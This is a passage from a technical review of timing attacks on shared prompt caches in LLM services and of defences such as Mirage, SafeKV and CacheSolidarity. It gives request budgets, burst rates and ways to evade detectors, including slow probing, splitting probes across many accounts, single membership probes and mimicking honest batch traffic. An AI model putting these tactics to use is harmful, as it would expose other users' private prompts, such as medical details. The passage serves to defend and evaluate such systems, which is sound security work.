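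These figures also leave out the dummy requests that surround each batch of candidates. The attacker needs more dummies on each side than the server can process at once. The server's maximum was 16 in the tests, so each batch needs at least 17 dummies on each side, or 34 in total. Wu and colleagues took their measurements with one candidate per batch, so 148 candidate requests require at least 5,180 requests in total. With 50 candidates per batch, the total would be about 250. A rate limit counts the dummies too, so a rate-limited attacker would use large batches.

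Song and colleagues averaged 5.57 guesses per recovered token. They timed each guess ten times, each time against a prompt sure to miss the cache, which makes 20 requests per guess and about 111 per token. This total seems to exclude the 15 requests they used to clear the cache. If an attacker had to clear it before each of the ten timings, a token would take roughly 840 more requests and nearly five minutes. The average covers only the tokens they recovered, and they gave up on a position after 80 wrong guesses. Among 200 system prompts, the more successful half yielded about 12 tokens each. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests.

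SpliceLeak's figure of 63 requests per token comes from trying 21 candidates three times each. The researchers always included the right token among the 21 so they could test the timing signal separately from the guessing. They expect free-form questions to require 100 candidates or more, which would mean at least 300 requests per token.

The average number of requests per token is misleading because some tokens take far more than others. PromptPeek recovered more than 90% of tokens with fewer than ten candidate requests each, but a few took thousands. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it. When the attacker knew the template of a fitness prompt, 60 candidate requests recovered the user's gender, age, weight and height. Rate limits therefore give the least protection to short private details in a format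 the attacker already knows.

### How many requests fit before the text expires

Suppose an attacker wants to recover 50 tokens and needs 113 requests for each, or 5,650 in all. The attack takes 94 minutes at 60 requests per minute, but less than two minutes at 3,000 per minute.

The table shows how much an attacker could do with one account's whole allowance before a cached text expires, assuming nothing renews the text. The estimates use 113 requests per recovered token and 52 per membership test, the number Sun and Xiao used for a text of 1,024 tokens on a busy engine.

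| Retention | Tokens recovered at 60 per minute | Tokens recovered at 3,000 per minute | Texts tested at 60 per minute | Texts tested at 3,000 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 132 | 5 | 288 |
| 1 hour | 31 | 1,592 | 69 | 3,461 |
| 24 hours | 764 | 38,230 | 1,661 | 83,076 |

With five-minute retention, the lower limit would nearly stop an attacker from reconstructing a one-off question, but it would still allow five membership tests. With 24-hour retention, the same limit would let an attacker recover about a page of text if the guesses were good enough. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues listed cache lifetimes of five to ten minutes at OpenAI, one hour by default at Google and "hours to days" at DeepSeek. The same request limit would therefore have given very different protection at different companies.

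A provider can also make an attacker send more requests to recover each token. Song and colleagues tried sharing cached text only in units of several tokens, so that the attacker had to guess a whole unit correctly to get a hit. Increasing the unit from one token to four raised the average number of requests per token attempted from 215 to 471, and the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%. At 60 requests per minute, an attempt at one token would take about eight minutes instead of four. Larger units would not protect a long text that the attacker can guess in full.

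Limits on tokens can slow reconstruction more than limits on requests, because every probe repeats the known part of the prompt. If that part is 4,000 tokens long, 5,650 probes contain about 23 million input tokens. An account limited to one million tokens per minute would need 23 minutes to send them, even if it could make 3,000 requests per minute. But token limits have this effect only if the provider counts cached tokens, as OpenAI does and Anthropic does not.

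### Does a probe keep the text alive?

Anthropic renews an entry each time anyone uses it, so a probe that hits it extends its lifetime. Self-hosted engines usually have no fixed lifetime. According to Wu and colleagues, vLLM records when each block was last used, and both vLLM and SGLang evict the least recently used text when memory runs out. A hit therefore protects the matched text from eviction for a while.

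In a reconstruction, each probe matches and refreshes only the part of the prompt that the attacker already knows, which limits how much the refreshing helps. The rest keeps ageing from the victim's last request. Wu and colleagues check for eviction by resending an old wrong guess. If it has disappeared from the cache, the victim's older text has probably gone too.

On such an engine, how long an attacker has depends on other customers' traffic. Wu and colleagues simulated users who each sent 0.004 requests per second, based on ChatGPT's allowance of 40 messages every three hours. With up to 200 users on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, PromptPeek recovered nearly whole prompts. With more users, it recovered much less of each prompt because new requests filled the memory sooner. It also recovered less when it sent candidates in very small batches, since each token took longer to find. A rate limit should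 have a similar effect on a busy engine, but it would have much less effect on a quiet one with plenty of memory.

Cache expiry does not protect text that customers keep using. Every request to a busy application renews the cached copy of its system prompt, and Song and colleagues could trigger such a request themselves. Each new turn in a long conversation also renews the cached copy of the earlier turns if it resends them.

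Renewal also helps an attacker watch for a particular text, because the attacker's own entry lasts past its normal retention period only if another tenant has used it. By probing just after each five-minute expiry, the attacker could detect almost every use of the text. Each reading takes 52 requests, or about ten per minute, so a limit of 60 per minute would let the attacker watch five texts continuously. The method depends on entries expiring promptly, which a provider could prevent by varying their lifetimes.

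### Why an average limit misses a burst

Sun and Xiao's membership test detects a cache hit by using the attacker's own requests queued around the probe. It works best when no other customer's request arrives among them, so the attacker sends all 52 requests within a fraction of a second. A limit of 60 requests per minute may not affect them at all if it applies only to the total for each minute.

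To calculate how fast the burst has to be, Sun and Xiao assume that other requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per second. This is called a Poisson process. The chance that none arrives during a window of *w* seconds is

chance of a clear window = e<sup>−λ*w*</sup>

The window lasts *w*<sub>0</sub> + (*n* − 1)/*r* seconds, where *n* is the number of requests in it and *r* is the rate at which the attacker sends them. *w*<sub>0</sub> is the length of the window when the attacker sends all the requests at once, about 22 ms on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

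For example, suppose 2.27 other requests arrive per second, about half of capacity in their tests, and the attacker wants an 80% chance of a clear window. The window can then last at most 98 ms, which leaves 76 ms for the burst after subtracting the fixed 22 ms. A reading of a 1,024-token text takes 51 requests within the window, so the attacker must send about 655 per second. The table gives the required rate in requests per second for other cases.

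| Other requests per second | Chance of a clear window | 4,096-token text | 1,024-token text | 256-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13 | 37 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 42 | 118 | 410 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95 | 265 | 922 |
| 2.27 | 50% | 64 | 176 | 614 |
| 2.27 | 80% | 236 | 655 | 2,280 |
| 2.27 | 90% | 737 | 2,048 | 7,127 |

Detecting a shorter text takes more requests, so the attacker has to send them faster to fit the burst between other requests. When those other requests arrive at more than 10.1 per second, even an instantaneous burst has less than an 80% chance of avoiding them all.

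The formula's prediction for the share of clear windows was within 0.1 of the measured share in 58 of 61 settings. But the attack can succeed without a clear window, since many interruptions don't disrupt it. On a larger GPU where the other traffic was short requests, Sun and Xiao still read 4,096-token texts with an advantage of 1.00 at up to 80 other requests per second, when most windows contained an interruption. A provider that sets its burst limit just below the rates in the table may therefore still be vulnerable.

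Sun and Xiao, citing OpenAI's guidance, note that providers may enforce a per-minute limit over shorter intervals. If a provider counts requests each second, a limit of 60 per minute allows only one request per second, and a burst of 51 needs a limit of about 3,000 per minute. This is a real obstacle to the test on a busy engine, but on an idle engine the test needs only four requests, and many ordinary applications send that many at once.

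### Spacing requests apart

A gateway could accept bursts of requests but pass them to the engine one at a time, with a minimum gap between them. Sun and Xiao approximated this by spacing out the attacker's requests while replaying recorded traffic. With a nominal gap of 5 ms, the attacker's advantage for 1,024-token texts fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.56 and 0.66. For 4,096-token texts it remained between 0.94 and 0.99, because the attacker needs fewer requests to read them. A gap of 20 ms lowered that to between 0.69 and 0.84.

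The gaps help by giving other requests time to arrive in between. At 20 ms apart, the 19 requests for a 4,096-token text take about 380 ms. With 2.27 other requests per second, there is only a 42% chance that none arrives during that time. When none did, spacing gave no protection, and the attacker read the cache correctly in all 284 uninterrupted trials with listeners of equal length.

On an idle engine, no other requests interrupt the reading. On an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, the attacker's advantage was still 1.00 with gaps of up to 30 ms between requests. Much wider gaps might let the engine finish each request before the next one arrives, leaving no queue for the listeners to measure. But the attacker could then start with a longer prompt. On the L40S, a 16,000-token prompt would keep the engine busy for about 1.2 seconds, long enough for the probe and two listeners to queue behind it at 300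 ms intervals. Sun and Xiao did not test gaps that wide.

Enforcing short gaps between requests can weaken the attack at busy times while barely delaying honest customers, though the gaps would have to apply across all accounts. A gap of 20 ms admits 50 requests per second, while the engine in the main tests could complete only about five or six. If a customer sent 50 requests together, the last would enter about a second late, but it would probably have queued for longer anyway.

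### Several accounts

If the provider applies limits or gaps to each account separately, an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts. In the example of 50 tokens, 19 accounts, each limited to 60 requests per minute, could finish within five minutes. For a membership test, a limit of 600 per minute enforced each second allows each account ten requests per second, so six accounts could send the burst of 51. The attacker needs to obtain the accounts only once because later tests can reuse them.

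Chu and colleagues assume that an attacker can create and coordinate as many accounts as they like. Sun and Xiao assume only a few, and their results do not depend on how the provider uses account identities. Deposits, identity checks and a waiting period before higher limits would make it harder to use many accounts, and a provider that could link the accounts could apply one limit to the whole group. Usage charges alone are unlikely to deter anyone, because one reading on a busy engine takes 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens, which costs 7 to 9 cents at $4 per million.

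A relay's customers share one account, so the provider's limit has to be high enough for their combined traffic. One customer could use much of that allowance for an attack unless the relay sets its own limits.

### What tight limits cost honest customers

Many honest customers also send large numbers of requests. At the rate Wu and colleagues used for their simulated users, 250 people together send one request per second. A limit of 60 per minute would therefore cover the average load of an application with 250 users behind one account, but not its peaks.

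A tight rate limit would slow batch work more. A company that wants to sort 10,000 documents, one per request, can submit them in just over three minutes at 3,000 requests per minute. At 60 per minute, it would need nearly three hours. Sun and Xiao note that such jobs can look just like their attack, because both send many long prompts at once and ask for one token in reply. A limit tight enough to block the attacker's burst would also slow these customers, and a token limit low enough to prevent a single reading would reject some ordinary long documents.

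A provider could reduce this drawback by keeping the high limits for batch jobs and returning all of a job's results together, some time after the work is done, so that the customer can't see when each request finished. Interactive requests would have a tighter limit, but that limit would still have to allow for applications that send several requests at once, and four requests are enough to test a text on an idle engine.

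## How can probing be recognised from the pattern of requests?

The content of requests distinguishes an attacker from a busy customer better than a rate limit does, because a rate limit only counts requests. An attacker reconstructing a prompt repeatedly sends the part they already know, each time with a different guess at the end. If a cached record begins "Patient: Maria Lopez. Diagnosis:", the attacker might try "asthma", then "gout", then "lupus". A doctor using the same record would normally ask only a few questions about it.

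Yan and Zhang call this pattern fan-out, because many continuations branch from one opening. Self-caching makes fan-out hard to avoid, because an attacker learns nothing by repeating a guess. Sending several copies of a guess almost simultaneously does not help either, at least on the test service in *Isonomy*, where the router sent the later copies to the server that had already cached the text from the first.

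A membership test leaves no such pattern, since it may take only one probe.

### How many probes does a secret take?

Yan and Zhang use information theory to set a lower bound on the number of probes. They measure a secret in bits, where each bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. If the secret contains *H* bits and a probe reveals at most *C* bits, an attacker who wants to be certain of the answer needs

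probes ≥ *H* / *C*

An attacker needs at least 40 probes to recover a 40-bit secret, which is one of about a trillion possibilities, if each probe reveals 1 bit. If each reveals 0.06 bits, Yan and Zhang's rough estimate for a padded probe, the minimum is 667. Mirage leaves the first probe unpadded, so if that probe reveals a full bit, the minimum falls to 651 (1 + 39/0.06). Yan and Zhang's strongest result against Mirage implies 0.26 bits per probe, which would lower the minimum to 154.

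An attacker who can accept some wrong answers needs slightly fewer probes. The full formula subtracts *h*(ε) + ε log<sub>2</sub>(*M* − 1) from *H*, where ε is the chance of a wrong answer, *M* is the number of possible secrets and *h*(ε) is the information in a yes-or-no event with probability ε. Accepting one wrong answer in ten reduces the minimum from 40 probes to 36, or from 667 to 593.

An unpadded probe can also reveal more than one bit, because its timing shows how much of the prompt matched. If the attacker could distinguish 1,024 match lengths, each probe could reveal up to 10 bits, and the minimum number of probes would fall to four.

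Real attacks need far more probes than the minimum, because most guesses are wrong and each wrong guess rules out only one possibility. Suppose the 40-bit secret is five words, each drawn from a list of 256 that are equally likely. One guess at a word reveals only 0.037 bits on average. An attacker who works through the list for each word in turn needs about 640 probes, even with no defence.

The bound is much weaker for small secrets. Whether a patient has a particular disease is at most one bit of information, so an attacker may need only one probe. A detector can therefore rely on fan-out only when the secret has many possible values.

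### How Mirage keeps score

Mirage first splits each prompt into an opening and a continuation. The opening ends at a point that stays fixed as the prompt grows, such as the end of a system prompt. Mirage gives each opening a sensitivity weight between 0 and 1, and ignores openings with a weight of 0.

In the experiments, the weight came from lists of medical terms, personal names, financial terms and patterns such as email addresses. Yan and Zhang advise providers not to depend on such lists. A provider can instead give every request to a private service a weight of 1, then lower the weight for text it knows to be public. A weight above 0 only makes Mirage start counting and does not slow a request by itself.

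Next, Mirage computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the whole continuation and checks whether it has already seen that hash after the same opening. An exact retry repeats the earlier hash, but any change produces a new one, so an attacker cannot disguise a guess by placing it in the middle of a fixed template.

Mirage then updates a risk score:

new score = 0.995<sup>*t*</sup> × old score + *w* × *n*

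Here *t* is the number of seconds since the last update, *w* is the sensitivity weight, and *n* is 1 for a new continuation and 0 for a repeat, although a provider can choose to count repeats too. If the new score is above 1, Mirage delays the reply until it looks like a cache miss. The score is capped so that nobody can keep an opening locked indefinitely by flooding it with guesses.

The table follows one user and an opening with a weight of 1.

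| Time | Request | Score | Does Mirage pad it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First question | 1.00 | No |
| 10 s | First question again | 0.95 | No |
| 20 s | Second question | 1.90 | Yes |
| 25 s | Third question | 2.86 | Yes |
| 200 s | First question again | 1.19 | Yes |
| 260 s | First question again | 0.88 | No |
| 270 s | Fourth question | 1.84 | Yes |

The first question brings the score to exactly 1, which is not above the threshold, so the user gets one unpadded probe. Each later new question adds 1 to what remains of the old score. That remainder shrinks but never reaches zero, so by this formula Mirage pads a user's second new question however long they wait.

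Yan and Zhang instead describe the default as allowing one unpadded new continuation each time the score decays, which would require a slightly higher threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, for example, a user could ask a second question without padding after 138 seconds, when the first question's contribution has fallen to 0.5.

In chat services, each turn usually resends the earlier turns with something added, so it counts as a new continuation. With the default threshold, Mirage would pad every turn after the first in a conversation with a sensitive opening.

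Mirage keeps a separate score, or ledger, for each combination of signed-in user and opening. All anonymous users share one ledger per opening, so an attacker does not get another free probe by reconnecting from a new address. However, Yan and Zhang define a single list of known continuations for each opening, shared by all users, so a probe that exactly repeats another tenant's whole prompt counts as a retry and adds nothing to the score.

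The scores are stored in ordinary server memory, separate from the KV cache, so flushing the cache does not reset them. Tracking 10,000 sensitive openings takes about 35 MiB, and each decision takes about 6 microseconds. The prototype keeps everything in one process, but a service with several gateways would have to share the scores between them, or an attacker could probe once at each gateway without penalty.

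How much the free probe reveals depends on how good the attacker's best guess is. If the secret is one of 500 equally likely names, a single guess is right 0.2% of the time. If the attacker is 50% sure, the free probe confirms the guess half the time. A provider can remove the free probe by setting the threshold below 1, but then even an honest user's first request is slow. Allowing two or three free probes instead of one did not make honest cache hits faster.

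### What happened to the attacks

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on 500 synthetic medical consultations. Each combined a patient name from US Census lists with a condition and question from a public medical dataset, and all used the same system prompt. They ran three published attacks against three models, first with no defence and then with Mirage.

The attack by Song and colleagues looked for the first hidden token among 467 candidates. The attack by Zheng and colleagues looked for a name and a condition, and OptiLeak looked for each sensitive token.

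| Model | Song and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 92.4% → 0.2% | 59.4% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 33.4% → 0% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 81.8% → 0% |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 6.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 67.6% → 0% |

The figures are the shares of targets recovered without and with Mirage. The remaining 0.4% is two targets out of 500. With a separate cache for each tenant, the same attacks still recovered up to 1.0% of targets by guessing, so the 0.4% is not clear evidence that the attacks worked against Mirage.

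These attacks are easy to detect, however, because they try hundreds or thousands of guesses and Mirage starts padding at the second guess. The results therefore mainly confirm that padding defeats these attacks once it is on, and provide little evidence of how well Mirage would recognise more careful probing.

The test also made sensitive text easier to recognise than it might be in practice, because the patients' names came from the same kind of Census-style lists as the names in Mirage's word lists. A provider that relied on such word lists could miss unfamiliar names or text in other languages. Metering the whole service would avoid this problem.

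### How often does it flag honest users?

Many people may have good reasons to ask different questions about one document. To measure how Mirage affects them, Yan and Zhang first gave all users a single shared score. Mirage padded 93% of requests when honest users sent a steady stream of different questions after the same sensitive opening, and none when they repeated the same question.

With a separate ledger for each user, Mirage padded none of the different questions either. But this result comes from a simulation, and under the default formula it is possible only if no user asks a second new question about the document. A test with real conversations could give a much higher padding rate.

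Separate ledgers also require the provider to know which user sent each request. If a relay sends all its customers' requests through one account, Mirage treats those customers as a single user with very varied questions, as in the test with the shared score. The relay would have to identify each customer to the provider or run the detector itself.

A false alarm in Mirage only delays the answer, so reacting to the second new continuation is reasonable. A provider that suspended accounts instead would need a much higher threshold, because acting on such weak evidence would lock out many honest customers.

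### Caches that match by meaning

Some services also use a semantic cache, which stores whole replies and reuses a stored reply when a new question means nearly the same as an earlier one. A hit skips the model, which saved about 70 to 450 ms in Yan and Zhang's tests, depending on the model.

An attacker typically sends a rapid series of questions with nearly the same wording but a different entity, such as a disease, in each, while an honest user may ask about one entity in several ways. Yan and Zhang count the different entities that people ask about rather than hashes of the questions, because rewording a question changes its hash but not its meaning.

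The detector converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with one stored example for each entity it has already seen. If the cosine similarity to any example is above 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, the detector assigns the question to that entity. Otherwise, it counts the question as a new entity and adds 1 to the score for that area of meaning. The score falls by 2% per second. When the score passes 4, the detector starts padding cache hits in that area.

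If someone asks about a new disease every second, the score rises from 1.00 to 1.98, 2.94, 3.88 and 4.80, so padding starts with the fifth disease. If the requests come every 15 seconds, the score never reaches 4, whether they come from an ordinary user or an attacker.

In Yan and Zhang's data, rewordings of one question had an average similarity of 0.835, compared with 0.445 for an attacker's questions about different entities. The average for rewordings is only just above the cut-off of 0.80, so the detector probably counts some of them as new entities. The threshold of 4 allows for a few such mistakes.

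Yan and Zhang tested the detector on 40 medical topics with the same three models, running 100 trials of each attack.

| What the attacker wants to know | Guessing | No defence | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone asked about a given topic | 50% | 99% | 47–54% |
| Which of 10 topics someone asked about | 10% | 96–99% | 4–13% |
| Which of 40 topics someone asked about | 2.5% | 54–62% | 1–3% |

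The detector padded no honest requests, whether users reworded one question or asked about varied topics. The test used real embeddings and simulated hit and miss times.

In the first row, a success rate near 50% is possible only if the detector was already padding that area when the attacker asked. A single membership test involves one topic and adds at most 1 to the score, so it would normally go through without padding.

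### Watching who reuses a block

Mirage keeps suspicious text in the shared cache and hides the timing of the reply. Two other systems instead restrict who can reuse the text. Later probes then miss the cache and the engine processes the text again, so observers whose requests are queued behind the probes also learn nothing.

Chu and colleagues built one of these systems, SafeKV, into SGLang. At first, SafeKV lets only the creator of a cached block reuse it. In the background, it checks the block's text for private information with fixed patterns, then with a small language model, and finally, in unclear cases, with the model that serves customers. If it finds nothing private, it lets everyone share the block.

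The checks sometimes miss private information, so SafeKV also monitors how people use each shared block. It calculates a reuse diversity ratio by dividing the number of different users by the number of cache hits in a short period. The ratio is 0.5 if 40 users hit a block twice each, but 0.02 if one account hits it 50 times. When the pattern looks suspicious, SafeKV makes the block private to its creator again.

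Chu and colleagues give two opposite descriptions of the suspicious pattern. When they describe the design, it is a high ratio of users to hits on a block that almost nobody except its creator had used before. In their security analysis, it is a ratio that stays low for several periods, because an attacker adds many hits but few users. Neither rule catches both kinds of probing. The first could catch an attacker who sends one probe from each of five accounts, which gives a ratio of 1, while the second could catch an attacker who sends 50 probes from one account.

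An experiment with SafeKV used the low-ratio rule with five-second periods. An attacker kept probing a sensitive text that SafeKV had wrongly shared. The attacker could easily tell hits from misses until the monitor reacted. The AUC then fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, and stayed there. The monitor therefore limits how long a mistake lasts, but an attacker who needs only one answer may get it before the monitor reacts.

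The experiment also probed one known target repeatedly, whereas an attacker reconstructing a prompt has to guess the secret. A wrong guess hits only the opening the attacker already knows, not the block that contains the secret. If the opening is a popular template, hits from its many honest users may hide the extra ones. The right guess adds just one hit to the secret block, which is too few to show a pattern.

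The monitor can also mistake harmless use for probing. A public document that suddenly becomes popular looks suspicious under the high-ratio rule, and a template that a few customers use heavily looks suspicious under the low-ratio rule. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that a sensitive setting would reduce the reuse of popular text, but they do not report how often this happens.

### Flagging the block where prompts diverge

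CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each cached block and whether the block is flagged. When a user's request reuses blocks that somebody else created, CacheSolidarity flags the last one that matches. After a flagged block, users can reuse only blocks they created themselves. The system does not examine the text or count probes.

Suppose blocks 1 and 2 contain a template, and block 3 contains a customer's name. User 1 sends a prompt with the name John. User 2 sends the same template with the name Alice, which hits blocks 1 and 2, so CacheSolidarity flags block 2. User 3 is an attacker who guesses John. The engine reuses the template but recomputes the name, because block 3 belongs to User 1. The correct guess looks like a wrong one, but User 1 can still reuse all three blocks.

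If the attacker had come second and guessed wrongly, their own probe would have flagged block 2 and spoiled any further guesses. More accounts would not help, because the flag applies to everyone except the owner of the next block. But a correct guess would have hit block 3 before block 2 was flagged. CacheSolidarity also cannot protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag.

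Pennas and colleagues estimated how often these two gaps matter. They took prompts from four public datasets, hid the private words and asked BERT, a small language model from 2018, to guess them. An attacker could have recovered a secret on the first try in 3.2% of prompts on average, ranging from 1.5% to 5.0% across the datasets. At most 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first block. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of prompts, and the researchers' own version of SafeKV protected 97.0%.

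These percentages depend on how well the attacker guesses. An attacker who knew the victim or used a newer model would guess right on the first try more often. A membership test starts with a complete candidate, so it needs only one try. When Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity with its protection always on, their listeners detected the first hit on another tenant's text with an advantage of about 0.98.

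CacheSolidarity also flags honest sharing. Suppose two customers use the same instructions, but only the first adds a public manual. The second customer's request flags the end of the instructions, so when a third customer sends the instructions and the manual, the engine has to process the manual again. According to Pennas and colleagues, such false alarms make the cache hit rate 5–10% lower than with unrestricted sharing. The checks themselves add only 0.007 ms per request.

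Sun and Xiao could read the flags because a flag's position depends on the victim's prompt. When that prompt matches more of another user's cached text, the flag lands on a later block, and the next user can reuse more of that text. They also found that the public code didn't clear a block's old flags when the block received new text, so those flags interrupted unrelated cache hits at random. A one-line change fixed this.

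A component called the Activator can turn the protection off when the response times of cache hits and misses overlap so much that an attacker should not be able to tell them apart. It estimates the overlap from the request rate and average prompt length over the last second, using measurements made in advance. In a ten-minute test, no attack succeeded when the Activator kept the protection on whenever the overlap was about 60% or less.

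But the Activator uses only the TTFT of the request that hits or misses, so it could turn protection off on a busy server while listeners still work. Sun and Xiao could not test this because the public code does not include the Activator. An operator can avoid the risk by setting the overlap threshold to 100%, which keeps protection on all the time.

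## Can a patient attacker avoid detection?

The published attacks that Mirage stopped send guesses as fast as possible. An attacker who knows how the detector computes its score could instead wait between probes, spread them across several accounts, try to learn something simpler, or imitate an ordinary customer's traffic.

### Waiting for the score to fall

Mirage's risk score falls by 0.5% per second, so old probes gradually stop counting. Yan and Zhang argue that waiting does not help the attacker, because the victim's text will probably leave the cache first. They treat eviction as a random event with a constant rate of λ per second. For *k* probes sent Δ*t* seconds apart,

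chance that the text survives = e<sup>−λ*k*Δ*t*</sup>

Long waits lower the score but also lower this chance, while short waits keep the text in the cache but trigger padding.

At the default threshold of 1, an attacker would have to wait about two hours between unpadded probes, which allows about a dozen a day. Each probe adds 1 to the score, and Mirage pads the probe if the total is above 1. The next probe therefore escapes padding only once the old score is so small that rounding erases it, which takes about two hours in double-precision arithmetic. Yan and Zhang give the wait as 138 seconds, but that is how long a score of 2 takes to fall to 1, and a new probe would then raise it back to 2 and be padded.

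A threshold of 1.5 fits Yan and Zhang's description better. With that threshold, the attacker waits 138 seconds after the first probe and 219 seconds after each later one, which is the time a score of 1.5 takes to fall to 0.5. This allows about 390 probes a day without exceeding the threshold.

The table shows what one account could do at this pace if the victim's text stayed in the cache for a fixed time. The secret is one of 500 equally likely names, and each free probe gives a correct answer.

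| Text stays cached for | Free probes per account | Chance of finding the name | Accounts needed to try all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 0.4% | 250 |
| 30 minutes | 9 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 1 hour | 17 | 3.4% | 30 |
| 12 hours | 198 | 40% | 3 |
| 24 hours | 395 | 79% | 2 |

The eviction argument is sound for a busy server that keeps text for a few minutes. If text lasts five minutes on average, it has less than one chance in 1,000 of surviving ten waits of 219 seconds. If it lasts an hour on average, the chance is 54%.

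Several providers now keep cached text for much longer. Microsoft normally clears it after five to ten idle minutes, but its extended retention lasts up to 24 hours. Yan and Zhang expect the engine to evict tensors when GPU memory is full, but extended retention moves them to other storage instead. DeepInfra's *Prompt Cache Retention* describes an option that guarantees reuse for five minutes or an hour, however busy the service is.

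OpenAI offers minimum cache lifetimes of 30 minutes and 12 hours on its newer models, but these apply to the discount for cached tokens. OpenAI does not promise that every request within the period will reuse the stored tensors or run faster. An attacker who relies on timing could therefore lose the signal before the period ends, but one who can see the bill would still see the discount. How long OpenAI and Microsoft keep cached prompts matters mainly to people who share an account or organisation.

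Yan and Zhang reply that a provider should choose a decay rate slow enough for the text to expire first. For 24-hour retention and a threshold of 1.5, limiting a persistent attacker to one unpadded probe a day would require a decay factor of about 0.999987 per second. An honest user's second new question about the same document would then avoid padding only if it came at least 15 hours after the first, so Mirage would pad almost every follow-up question.

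The detector for semantic caches discards past activity sooner, and questions sent 15 seconds apart never trigger it. At that pace, an attacker could go through all 40 topics in Yan and Zhang's test in about ten minutes.

### What the tests of slow probing found

Yan and Zhang tested an attacker who spreads different candidates over time. The attack named the right candidate 76.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for guessing. They regard this as an upper limit, because the test made three idealised assumptions:

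- The score returned to exactly zero before each candidate.
- The victim's text stayed in the cache throughout.
- The attacker's own probes never added anything to the cache.

Guaranteed retention would make the second assumption realistic while the guarantee lasts. If the threshold is a little above 1, the score does not have to reach exactly zero, so a patient attacker can do without the first assumption.

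The third assumption is harder to meet. The attacker took five readings of each candidate, and on a real server self-caching would spoil the last four. An attacker limited to one reading per candidate would do worse, though nobody has measured by how much under long retention. When Yan and Zhang made repeated probes count towards the score, the success rate fell to 25.5%, still about 50 times the guessing rate.

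They also ran the test without resetting the score for each candidate. The attack picked the right candidate out of eight 11% to 12% of the time, whether Mirage allowed zero, one, two or three free probes. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. If three free probes had given clear answers, the attacker would have found the right candidate about half the time. The free probes evidently gave almost no information, so the test cannot show whether waiting for more of them would help the attacker. The test also used the 1.8-billion-parameter model, on which timing attacks work poorly even with no defence. A free probe should be much more informative on a larger model.

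In another test, the attacker sends a candidate, waits for the score to fall, and then sends exactly the same prompt again. By default, Mirage does not count exact repeats, so the second request can escape padding. Over 200 trials, the AUC was 0.501, about chance, because the first request had already put the candidate in the cache. When the researchers removed that effect and kept the victim's text in place, the AUC rose to 0.975. Counting repeats lowered it to 0.516.

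A provider that is unsure of its eviction rate can therefore count repeated requests, though this will also pad responses to some honest users who retry a failed request. Counting repeats does not stop an attacker who sends each candidate only once.

### Splitting the probes among accounts

Mirage pools the scores of anonymous users but keeps a separate one for each signed-in user, so each new account brings another free probe.

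Yan and Zhang write that Mirage can still stop attacks from many accounts with separate scores, but their rules support this claim only for anonymous traffic. The simulation they cite measures how many honest requests Mirage pads, and they report no attack that uses several signed-in accounts.

Splitting also works well with waiting. In the example above, an attacker would need 30 accounts to try all 500 names in an hour but only two to try them in a day, and neither of those two accounts would exceed its threshold.

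The provider could go back to one score for everyone who uses an opening. Extra accounts would then be useless, but Mirage padded 93% of honest requests in this setting. The provider could also group accounts that share a payment card, an address or a pattern of use. That makes the attack harder, but the protection depends on how well the provider can link accounts, which the tests of Mirage did not cover.

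### Asking for less

A membership test needs only one probe, so a detector that counts different continuations of one opening does not flag it. The detector also misses the burst of requests that Sun and Xiao use on a busy server, because only one request contains the candidate text and the others contain fresh random text that shares no opening with it.

An attacker can also test many texts this way. Mirage keeps a separate score for each opening, so a user can send one probe about each of 100 documents without penalty. The provider could add a score for each user that covers all documents, but a search tool that reads 100 documents for an honest customer would raise that score too.

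Yan and Zhang do give a rule for choosing the number of free probes. If *p* is the chance that the attacker's best guess is right before any probing, and α is the chance of a successful free probe that the provider will accept, then

free probes ≤ α / *p*, rounded down

For 500 equally likely names and an α of 1%, the rule allows five unpadded probes. For a yes-or-no question whose two answers the attacker considers equally likely, the limit is 0.02, which rounds down to zero. Under this rule, a service that wants to protect yes-or-no facts must therefore pad the first probe, which slows every honest user's first request. Even then, Sun and Xiao's attacker can detect the cache hit from the timing of the requests queued behind the probe.

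### Looking like an honest customer

A provider might look for the burst itself. Sun and Xiao argue that this cannot work if some honest customers send similar bursts, as a company might when it sorts long documents in batches and asks for one-token labels.

The attacker studies how such companies behave, opens accounts that look like theirs, and sends a batch with the same sizes, settings and timing. One of the documents begins with the candidate text and continues with random words. The batch differs from a legitimate one only in its content.

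Any rule that looks at timing, length, settings or account details must therefore treat the attacker's batches and honest ones alike. If the rule blocks 1% of honest batches, 99% of the attacker's get through. To block half of the attacks, the provider would have to block half of the honest batches too. This assumes that the attacker can copy the honest pattern closely, since a poor copy would be easier to catch.

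Sun and Xiao measured some of the advantage an attacker loses by using this disguise. They gave their requests the lengths found in a public record of real conversations. For a cached text of 4,096 tokens, copying the output lengths left the attacker's advantage at 1.00, but copying the input lengths lowered it to between 0.88 and 0.92 because requests of uneven length mark the engine's steps less precisely.

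The provider can either return each batch's results together much later or read the content of requests. With the delay, the customers who sent the batches lose the faster replies that the shared cache could have given them. A content filter might recognise a medical record in the middle of a batch, but honest batches contain medical records too. If the filter instead refuses a request because it would hit another customer's text, the attacker learns from the refusal what they would have learned from the hit.

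### The same contest over image classifiers

Security researchers have already tried to detect attacks on image classifiers by looking for similar queries. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture can send it many slightly altered copies and watch how the label changes. An altered copy that fools the classifier is called an adversarial example.

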